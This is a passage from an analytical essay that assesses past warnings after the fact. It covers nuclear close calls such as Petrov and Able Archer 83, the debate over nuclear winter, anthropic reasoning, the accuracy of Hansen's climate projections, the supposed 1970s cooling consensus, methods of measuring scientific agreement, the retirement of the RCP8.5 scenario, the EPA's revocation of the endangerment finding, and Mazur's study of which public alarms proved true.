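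The later evidence makes Dillon's confidence hard to defend and Bundy's 1 in 100 look low, but it doesn't show that Kennedy's odds were right. Experts' answers depended so much on whether Tetlock and Lebow asked them about peace or about violence that it would be unreasonable to expect a precise number.

### Luck and deterrence

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has made the fullest case that luck helped prevent nuclear war. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that some crises ended safely even though the controls had failed, and that people who overlook this become too confident that leaders can manage the next crisis. If Arkhipov had been on a different submarine, no Soviet or American safety procedure would have made up for his absence.

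The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that deterrence is robust. Leaders have often started wars because they expected to win with few losses, but no leader could fail to see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved as this theory predicts during the Cuban missile crisis, making threats and then looking for a way out once the danger became obvious. On this view, their fear was enough to make them compromise, without any need for luck.

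People who believe in deterrence can also use the list of close calls as evidence for their view. Hellman lists 22 dangerous events besides the Cuban crisis, not counting war games. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 10 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 80 per cent. Survival is therefore evidence for the lower figure, by about 8 to 1, and a longer list would strengthen that evidence. The calculation doesn't refute Hellman, who doesn't claim that these events were as dangerous as Cuba. It does show that a critic of deterrence can't keep adding close calls and also treat most of them as narrow escapes, though one or two may have been.

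Much of the dispute over whether deterrence or luck has prevented nuclear war disappears if we separate deliberate war from accidental war. Deterrence is a theory about leaders who know what is happening and whose orders reach the people holding the weapons. It explains much less about incidents involving an exhausted submarine captain or a faulty computer. Deterrence and luck can both be right, because the best evidence for luck comes from such incidents and the best evidence for deterrence comes from the behaviour of heads of government.

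Both deterrence and luck may help explain why some false alarms did not lead to war. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. His reasoning relied on deterrence, since a small first strike would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. But a less sceptical officer might have been on duty and reported the attack as real. Even then, his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the report, so we can't assume that Petrov's decision alone prevented a war.

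### Able Archer, a verdict that keeps moving

Petrov's alarm came six weeks before Able Archer 83, the 1983 version of an annual exercise in which NATO practised its procedures for launching nuclear weapons. East-West relations were already bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, American troops had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Some Soviet aircraft went on alert during the exercise, which ended on 11 November without an attack. Experts have argued since about whether the Soviet Union nearly attacked because it mistook the exercise for a real attack.

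| Year | Assessment or disclosure | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | US intelligence concludes that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war | Less dangerous |
| 1988–1990 | Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, describes near panic in Moscow | More dangerous |
| 2015 | The US government releases a secret 1990 review that took the Soviet fear seriously | More dangerous |
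| 2018 | Researchers publish Soviet documents about the fear of a surprise attack | More dangerous |
| 2020 | A historian finds little alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies | Less dangerous |
| 2021 | The US government publishes a general's account of Soviet preparations to use nuclear weapons | More dangerous |

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) is the strongest challenge to the idea of a near-war. It argues that most accounts of a Soviet panic go back to Gordievsky, who remembered telegrams of 8 or 9 November suggesting that a countdown to attack might have begun. RYaN, the KGB project for detecting such an attack, was still at the research stage. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) adds that East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the situation. General Andrian Danilevich, the chief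 adviser on nuclear doctrine to the Soviet General Staff, remembered great tension in 1983 but said nobody had thought an attack likely. KGB archives remain closed, and generals may be reluctant to admit fear. Even so, this is good evidence that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack.

The evidence of an alert is harder to dismiss. Leonard Perroots, an American general who headed air force intelligence in Europe during the exercise, wrote a memo about it as he retired in January 1989. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a private research institute that campaigns for the release of government records, he reported that the alert of one Soviet air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles replies that this doesn't prove crews loaded live weapons, and that leaders who expected war would have alerted far more than a few air units. He also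 notes that Perroots saw nothing very unusual at the time and changed his mind only after learning of Gordievsky's reports. These are good arguments that the Kremlin did not expect war, but they are weaker evidence that the airfields in East Germany and Poland were safe.

Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memo in 1989 thought his concerns were partly legitimate, because another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, with what they called "serious escalatory consequences". Nobody knows how Soviet commanders would have reacted to such an alert.

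In the 1990 review, a board that advised the president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". When the review was released, the National Security Archive (2015) announced that it showed the war scare was real. The board had interviewed more than 75 people, but it wrote before historians could read Warsaw Pact archives, and it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. The National Security Archive (2018) later argued from Soviet documents that senior figures had feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". That is a weaker claim than the one Miles attacks, because people can fear that an enemy might strike one day without believing that an attack is imminent.

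Access to the documents has since become part of the dispute. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original Perroots memo. The State Department then removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including the text of the memo, from its official history without announcing it. Researchers still have copies, but the deletion suggests that the remaining American records will emerge slowly. The journalist Michael Dobbs retells the events as a real crisis in *The Six Minute War* (2026) and spends little time on the sceptics. In *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of the book, Lewis (2026) suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. He finds this more unsettling in one way than the Cuban missile crisis, because in 1962 both governments at least knew they were in danger.

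Lewis compares 1983 with the autumn of 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and some reportedly put the odds at 50–50. As in 1983, no nuclear weapons were used, and nobody outside Moscow knows how close they came to being used. Hellman estimated that October that the war had raised the risk of a major nuclear war to about 17 per cent per year, the same as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. At that risk, there would still be a 58 per cent chance of three years without a major nuclear war, so a few such years would not refute his estimate.

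### Nuclear winter

The likelihood of a nuclear war is a separate question from its effects, and experts have changed their minds about the effects several times without any war to observe. In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences compared the smoke and dust from a nuclear war to those from a large volcanic eruption, which might cool the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) describes how that view changed. In the early 1980s the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen noticed that the panel had paid little attention to smoke from burning cities and forests. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that this smoke could block enough sunlight to cause months of severe cold, which they called a nuclear winter.

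Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out the warmth that winds carry inland from the oceans. More detailed models in the mid-1980s found less cooling, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider and a co-author wrote that "nuclear fall" would be a better name than "nuclear winter". Both sides had political reasons to care about the answer. Sagan's group said it published its work to promote arms control, and most of the early critics opposed disarmament.

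Computer models in this century have moved back towards the original warning. They include oceans and seasons, and they show sunlight heating the soot and lifting it too high for rain to wash it out. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would kill about 360 million people directly. If international food trade also stopped, more than 5 billion could starve within two years. The 1975 panel had also expected temporary damage to the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that the harm to health would far outlast that damage, because extra exposure to ultraviolet radiation raises a person's risk of skin cancer for life.

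Most of the remaining dispute is about the fires. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that rises high enough.

If each of these five numbers might be half or twice its best estimate, the total could be between 1/32 and 32 times its best estimate, although it would reach those extremes only if all five errors were in the same direction. The climate models take the chosen total as an input.

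In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small nuclear bombs. In the simulation, about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, compared with the 5 million tonnes that climate modellers usually assume for such a war. Those modellers objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too early. A team at Livermore found in 2020 that the result depends heavily on how much fuel the city contains.

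Real fires have partly tested the nuclear winter models twice. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed low, and he later admitted the mistake. In 2017, however, smoke from forest fires in western Canada reached the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, as the models predict. Smoke from a firestorm in a modern city might behave either way.

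The US Congress asked the National Academies for a new assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It identifies fires and their emissions, along with the response of ecosystems and societies, as among the least certain steps in predicting those effects, and finds that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next. The National Academies left radioactive fallout out of the study and recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. Experts therefore have no agreed verdict on the 1983 warning, because they accept the mechanism but still disagree about how much soot would rise.

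The possible famine matters as much as the argument about probability. By the 2022 estimates, famine would multiply the deaths from an American–Russian war about fifteenfold, while raising the annual risk of war from 0.1 to 1 per cent multiplies the expected deaths by ten. Someone could agree with the sceptics about deterrence and still find nuclear war the more urgent danger because of the famine its smoke might cause. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled a similar disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi thought it conservative to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

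### Judges who had to survive

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to judge it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that this distorts estimates of risk. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, people looking back over 80 years will always find that none occurred, whether the annual risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. So the absence of war no longer favours the lower figure, even by the modest ratio of 2 to 1, and the danger may be greater than the record suggests.

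*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the claim that this selection effect biases estimates based on the historical record. For example, if 1,000 worlds have an annual risk of 1 per cent and another 1,000 have a risk of 0.1 per cent, about 450 of the first group and 920 of the second will still have people in them after 80 years. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in should give the safer kind a 67 per cent chance, the same answer as before. The quiet record is still evidence of safety, even though every survivor sees one, because fewer people survive in the dangerous worlds.

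A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that there may be only one world, so there are no others to count. But a woman alive in 1962 could have written down both estimates of the risk and waited. She would have been less likely to survive until now if the higher estimate were right, so her survival is evidence for the lower one. Someone born in 1990 can read her note and use the same evidence. This probability reasoning seems right to me for ordinary people with memories and records, but it doesn't make the evidence strong.

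The selection effect still matters for anyone who collects verdicts instead of estimating risks. Suppose a hundred planets each receive a sound warning of a 20 per cent chance of extinction. On about eighty of them, the disaster does not happen and experts later meet to discuss the warning. If they judge by the outcome, they will all call it overblown, and nobody will be left on the other twenty planets to disagree. The effect would be weaker for most nuclear wars, because even the worst famine estimates leave billions of people alive. Some survivors would presumably write the history of the war, though perhaps without the archives and universities that the present argument depends on.

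## Climate warnings: testing projections and measuring agreement

Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts of global warming since about 1970, so later experts can compare these warnings with thermometer readings. But warming depends partly on how much carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases people emit, which scientists can't predict from physics. They therefore publish conditional projections, which estimate how much warming would follow from a stated path of emissions. If emissions take a different path, the projected warming can differ from the measured warming even if the physics was right.

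On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure human activity was already warming the planet. That year he and his colleagues published projections for three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, which they called "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts.

To test such a projection, we can split its error into two parts. Greenhouse gases trap heat, and scientists measure the added heating in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface (radiative forcing). Then

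projected warming ÷ actual warming = (projected heating ÷ actual heating) × (projected warming per unit of heating ÷ actual warming per unit of heating).

The first term on the right is the error in the assumed emissions, and the second is the error in the physics. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, gives the figures needed for a rough version of this test. The world warmed by 0.19 or 0.21 °C per decade between 1984 and 2017, depending on the temperature record, and the table uses 0.20.

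| Scenario | Projected warming per decade | Warming, relative to actual | Heating, relative to actual | Warming per unit of heating, relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 °C | 1.65 | almost 2 | about 0.85 |
| B | 0.28 °C | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| C | 0.16 °C | 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 1.3 |

Scenario B projected 40 per cent more warming than occurred, mostly because it assumed too much greenhouse gas. The largest error was in CFCs. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in 1983, before warnings about the ozone layer led to a treaty that cut CFC emissions. RealClimate subtracts 20 to 30 per cent from Scenario B's trend to allow for the extra heating it assumed and gets 0.20 to 0.22 °C per decade, almost exactly the observed trend. Dividing by 1.2 to 1.3 would be more accurate and gives 0.22 to 0.23 °C, which suggests that Hansen's model was slightly too sensitive.

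The values in the last column differ, even though all three scenarios used the same model, because the oceans take decades to warm up. In Scenario A the heating rose so fast that temperatures lagged behind it, while in Scenario C the heating levelled off after 2000 and temperatures kept catching up. The method therefore works best when the projected heating is fairly close to the real heating, as in Scenario B.

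Hansen's Scenario C came closer to the real temperature trend than Scenario B did because two errors partly cancelled. Scenario C had about 40 per cent less heating than the real world, but the model produced too much warming for a given amount of heating. A critic who compared only the temperatures might conclude that the world had warmed only as much as Hansen expected after drastic emissions cuts, even though carbon dioxide emissions kept growing.

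Critics of Hansen calculated almost the same trends but judged them more harshly. Climate Etc.'s *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018) puts the three scenarios at 0.34, 0.29 and 0.18 °C per decade from 1982 to 2017, and treats these trends as his main forecast. It also objects that Scenarios B and C included an imaginary volcanic eruption in 2015, whose cooling effect made the projected temperatures for 2017 look better than they should. This is a fair objection to comparing single years. The larger disagreement is over whether Hansen was claiming to forecast actual temperatures or to show how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. His most plausible scenario did well as a claim about the climate's response, but it was clearly too warm as a forecast, and people deciding policy in 1988 needed a good forecast of emissions as well as good physics. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist,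 made a less defensible criticism when he told Congress that the predictions were wrong by 300 per cent. According to RealClimate, he used a version of Hansen's graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C.

Attributing the projection's error to its emissions assumptions is the "conditions not met" defence in Tetlock's list. The defence is legitimate here because Hansen's team published the assumed gas concentrations in advance, so anyone can replace them with the measured ones.

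The result also depends on the dates chosen. By January 2026, RealClimate put the observed trend since 1984 at 0.23 °C per decade, against 0.29 for Scenario B, so the scenario's excess over the observed trend had shrunk from 40 per cent to 26 per cent. Some of that improvement may be temporary, because the most recent years were exceptionally hot.

Hansen's statement to the Senate that warming had already begun was a separate claim. Later simulations support it, since they put temperatures after 1985 well outside the range that natural causes would produce. But scientists in 1988 had much poorer estimates of that range, and RealClimate concedes that Hansen was taking a risk. He was right, though his 99 per cent confidence was probably more than the published evidence could justify at the time.

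### Seventeen projections

In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, applied the same idea to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. For each one they calculated

3.7 × Δ*T* ÷ Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* the change in heating from human causes. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming that a gradual doubling would bring. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

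| Test | Consistent | Too warm | Too cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of heating | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The adjustment left the average score at 0.69 but changed individual scores. Hansen's Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79, while a 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Several 1970s models forecast temperatures well partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They ignored the oceans' slow uptake of heat, which made them warm too readily, and they ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave them too little heating.

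"Consistent" is a fairly lenient standard, because an uncertain projection passes more easily than a precise one. The 2001 projection passed, although its adjusted skill score could have been anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. The actual heating is also uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much haze from burning fuel has cooled the planet. The 17 projections are not independent tests, since five came from Hansen's team. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, but the team published its code so that others could check the result.

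Even so, this is strong evidence for the basic warning. By the central estimates, all 17 projections were more accurate than a forecast of no change, and the earliest were published when the world had been cooling slightly for decades. In 1972 the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer predicted 0.6 °C of warming by 2000, and the actual warming was about 0.5 °C.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used the comparison in its *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*. But the success of old models doesn't guarantee that new ones are better. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that models run around 2020 show, on average, about 25 per cent faster warming since 1970 than was observed, because some of them are far too sensitive to carbon dioxide. The IPCC made its own estimates of future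 warming rather than simply averaging those models. The test also covers only the planet's average temperature, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about rainfall in India or the collapse of an ice sheet.

### The ice age that scientists supposedly agreed on

Climate scientists in the 1970s did not agree that an ice age was coming, though many sceptics say they were as sure of it as they are of warming now. If they had been, that would be a good reason to give less weight to their agreement now. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, tested the sceptics' claim by searching journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate change over the coming decades or century. They found 7 that pointed towards cooling, 44 towards warming and 20 that did neither. By 1983 other scientists had cited the warming papers 2,043 times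 and the cooling papers 325 times.

The idea of cooling had some basis. Temperatures in the northern hemisphere had fallen since the 1940s, and some scientists blamed haze from factories and farms, which reflects sunlight. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much haze could set off an ice age. Their paper received 144 of the 325 citations, some from critics who soon showed that it had exaggerated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. Its projection was also the only one that Hausfather and colleagues found too cool even after allowing for errors in the heating it assumed.

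The study's list of papers also shows how opinion changed. It has 5 cooling, 10 neutral and 13 warming papers up to the end of 1974, and 2 cooling, 10 neutral and 31 warming papers from 1975 to 1979. So there was never a consensus on cooling, but in the early 1970s there wasn't much of one on warming either, and people who remember the experts of 1973 as divided are right.

These counts don't measure how many scientists expected warming, because Peterson and colleagues classed a paper as "warming" if it merely calculated what doubled carbon dioxide would do, whether or not its author expected that to happen. They also followed up references by hand, so nobody can repeat the search exactly. However, the counts agree in direction with a 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists, who as a group leaned towards expecting slight warming.

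Much of the myth comes from journalism and selective quotation. People still cite a 1975 *Newsweek* article, "The Cooling World", but that same year the *New York Times* ran one headline about possible cooling and another about a warming trend. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report in which the National Science Board expected the present warm period to end and a glacial age to follow. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board said that human interference might already have changed the outcome.

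### Counting papers

Later researchers have used the same method to measure scientific agreement that humans are warming the planet. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers. John Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate nearly 12,000 abstracts, and Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) rated a random sample of more recent papers.

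| Study | Papers rated | No position | Rejected human-caused warming | Agreement among papers with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.1% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 69% | 0.15% | 99.5% |

Critics point out that the 97 per cent figure covers only the third of Cook's abstracts that took a position. Defenders reply that scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept, just as few astronomy papers mention that the Earth orbits the sun. Cook and colleagues partly checked this by asking scientists to rate their own papers based on the full text instead of the abstract. The scientists rated far fewer papers as taking no position, and 97 per cent of the papers that took one still agreed.

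A more serious problem is that most of the supporting abstracts said or implied that humans cause warming without saying how much. Only 64 abstracts stated outright that humans had caused most of it, and 9 stated outright that humans had caused less than half. The 97 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that experts agree that humans cause warming, weaker evidence that they agree on how much, and no evidence that they agree on how bad the damage will be. Counting papers also gives more weight to prolific authors, and it would miss dissenters whose work journals refused to publish.

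### Asking people, or watching whom they cite

Surveys measure agreement by asking experts directly. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82 per cent of 3,146 Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Among specialists who mainly published on climate, the figure was 97 per cent, but that was only 75 of 77 people. More than two thirds of the scientists they invited did not reply. "Significant" could also mean anything from a noticeable share of the warming to nearly all of it.

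A badly chosen question can ruin even a well-run survey. The philosopher Peter Vickers wants a permanent institute to poll scientists around the world. According to Coda Story, an early trial about the colour of grass drew many replies, but the data were almost useless because respondents debated whether colour exists outside the mind. In 2023 his team asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Colleagues at each institution sent out the invitations, and 6,807 of 20,085 scientists replied (34 per cent).

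Assessment panels can examine a question in much more detail than a survey. They can also report how uncertain their members are, as a US panel did in 1979 when it estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. But members have to agree on a text, so a panel may leave out a serious danger that only some of them believe in. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the summaries later but gives diplomats some influence over the wording.

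The sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, looked for a measure that needs no expert judgement. They mapped which papers on a subject cite each other, and used a computer to find groups of papers that mostly cite their own members. The importance of these divisions is called modularity. In its simplest form it is

*Q* = share of citations within groups − share expected if papers cited at random.

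Suppose a field has two camps of equal size, so that random citation would keep half of all citations within a camp. If 90 per cent stay within a camp, *Q* is 0.4, and if that share later drops to 60 per cent, *Q* drops to 0.1. Shwed and Bearman found that such divisions fade as scientists come to accept something as fact, for example that smoking causes cancer or that coffee doesn't.

In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman also describe how research developed over time. They call smoking research in the 1950s cyclical, because it kept returning to the same question. They describe climate research as a spiral, because it settled questions and quickly opened new ones, and research on vaccines and autism as flat, because scientists were not really divided and were responding to critics outside the field. These patterns could help anyone judging an old warning to date when specialists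 stopped disagreeing, without relying on the specialists' memories.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the method treats a lack of citations as a sign of disagreement. Experts on clouds and experts on ocean currents may not cite each other simply because they study different things. Citations could also make a fierce argument look like agreement, because critics cite the papers they attack, as the critics of Rasool and Schneider did. The method is more convincing when someone who knows the subject reads a sample of the papers and finds the same divisions.

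### When agreement is enough

None of these measures shows whether the experts are right. To judge that, Vickers (2022) proposes in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a "scientific fact". He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. The rule would be very useful for judging warnings, because an outsider could apply it without understanding the evidence.

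One objection is that the diversity condition excludes counterexamples. Nearly all physicists in 1890 would probably have called Newton's mechanics a fact, and Einstein later replaced it. Vickers can answer that those physicists were mostly well-off white men, but it isn't obvious that a more varied group would have doubted Newton. A better answer might be that Newton's laws remain extremely accurate at everyday speeds, so physicists narrowed the claim more than they abandoned it.

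The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody polled scientists in 1890, so a historian has to guess which claims would have reached 95 per cent agreement, already knowing which ones survived. Even if 60 independent claims qualified and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, because at that rate a run of 60 without a failure would happen about one time in twenty.

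*Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* raises a different difficulty. A theory's successful predictions show it is at least partly true, but often only later research shows which parts those predictions depended on. Scientists may therefore be right to trust a theory without being able to say exactly which of its claims will last.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that even his reviewers seem to accept some scientific claims as established facts. They probably do, but that doesn't show that his rule identifies the right claims. The rule seems a sensible guide for a claim such as "humans are warming the planet". It helps much less with the rest of a warning, because experts rarely come close to 95 per cent agreement on the size of a future harm, and whether a response is worth its cost isn't a purely scientific question.

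### The worst-case scenario

Since 2011, thousands of studies of climate damage have used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who were designing the next set of scenarios for climate models, wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions this high "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump responded by saying the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

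The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. had criticised the scenario for years. In *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, he argues that tens of thousands of papers and government policies built on them rest on "a foundation of sand". He later reported in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the highest of the final new scenarios has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept part of this criticism and say that RCP8.5 was never likely. Its designers placed it at around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without new climate policies, but many scientists later presented it as "business as usual", partly because the scenarios' builders and users communicated badly.

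The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 was easier to defend as a worst case in 2011 than it is now. Global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in the previous ten years, and at that pace they would have tripled in about 42 years. A sceptic could reply that such growth never lasts, and in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world even had enough recoverable coal. It is still reasonable to test a sea wall against an extreme case, but researchers who told the wall's owners to expect that case gave a misleading warning, even if their calculations were correct.

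Whether policy and technology have made RCP8.5 out of date depends on what would have happened without them. The new middle scenario, which roughly follows current policies, leads to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, or 1.7 °C less than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues credit policy and technology with roughly 0.7 °C of that difference, because they take the average of the scenarios without new policies, about 3.5 °C, as the most likely alternative. That is more reasonable than starting from the worst case, but an average of modellers' scenarios is not a probability forecast. Some published scenarios without climate policy had emissions low enough to make the gain close to zero. Solar panels might also have become much cheaper without the Paris Agreement, although German subsidies and Chinese investment helped to bring their price down.

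Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out very high temperatures. Even under the new middle scenario, there is about a 2 per cent chance of 4 °C or more of warming by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect. Warming could also exceed 4 °C under the new high scenario, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

Some studies that used RCP8.5 are still useful. A calculation of what 3 °C would do to wheat harvests can still be right if the world reaches 3 °C decades later than the scenario assumed, although farmers would have longer to adapt. A claim about harvests in 2060 is less reliable because it also depends on the scenario's emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities for their new scenarios, so future readers could make the same mistake with the new high scenario.

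### When a government disagrees with the scientists

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Most American climate regulation depended on this endangerment finding. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report that questioned much of the mainstream view of the danger. John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer wrote the report. Curry (2025) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, as calling them "a diverse team of independent experts".

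Other scientists disputed both the report and that description. More than 85 of them contributed to Dessler and Kopp (2025), *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Legal Planet's *The National Academies School the Trump Administration on Gold Standard Science* (2025) acknowledges that four of the five authors have impressive scientific credentials, but says Wright seems to have chosen them because they were all prominent critics of the consensus. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, appointed a committee of 16, including several people who had worked in the fossil fuel industry. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding still stood and now had even stronger evidence behind it, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*.

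McKitrick argued in Climate Etc.'s *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026) that the process was more open than the IPCC's, because the public could read and comment on the draft, whereas the IPCC chooses its authors in private and forbids reviewers to share drafts before publication. His point about confidentiality is fair, but the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments afterwards, and inviting comments doesn't make up for choosing only authors from one side. A panel chosen that way can find mistakes in the mainstream view, but its conclusions are poor evidence of what experts in general believe.

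The EPA revoked the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026. *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (Daly, 2026) called the revocation the president's most aggressive move against climate regulation. Trump said the finding had "no basis in fact", an argument the EPA does not make in its rule. An earlier draft had relied on the Department of Energy report, but officials removed those passages, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. RealClimate's *EPA's final ruling on CO2* (2026) quotes the final text, in which the agency says it is not relying on new findings about climate change.

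One likely reason is the law. E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* reports that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to disclose relevant findings of the National Academies when it makes rules. The five-author group had no such legal standing. The EPA would have had to defend a rule that disputed the science against the Academies' findings in court.

The 2026 decision should not be counted as an official finding that the climate warnings were overblown. The president said they were, but his agency did not say so in its rule, and most specialists had not changed their minds. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the decision in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The judges could uphold the decision on their reading of the Clean Air Act without ruling on whether greenhouse gases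 are dangerous.

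## What lists of past warnings show

A single case can support almost any view of warnings. People can cite the famine forecasts of 1968 to dismiss a new warning, or the ozone layer to argue that governments should act on it. Several researchers have instead collected many warnings and counted the false alarms. Their counts range from none of the warnings to all of them, mainly because they used different rules for which warnings to include.

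### Early signs of a true warning

Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, asked whether people can tell early which warnings to take seriously. He took his cases from *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), in which Edward Lawless and his team described more than 40 public alarms that had made major news. Mazur dropped those that posed no serious threat to human health, such as a fungus that attacked maize and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. He kept 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects including thalidomide, nerve gas, detergents and synthetic turf.

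Mazur then judged each warning by what scientists knew some 30 years later. He usually accepted the view of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences even if some scientists dissented, because anyone who searches long enough can find an expert to defend almost any warning. Where the evidence was still inconclusive, he went by what regulators had decided. For example, nobody knew whether very low doses of X-rays do harm, but regulators wanted people to avoid needless exposure, so he counted that warning as true. By these rules, he found 18 true warnings and 13 false ones.

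He also recorded things that a careful newspaper reader could have noticed at the start, such as where the first journalist to report the danger got the information. Early warnings about the X-ray machines that shoe shops used for fitting came from scientists with no grievance against the makers, while those about fluoride in drinking water came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison". Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups, so fewer than half of the warnings from officials and citizens were true.

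Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of similar dangers. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others, although Mazur had expected heavy publicity to be a sign of a false alarm.

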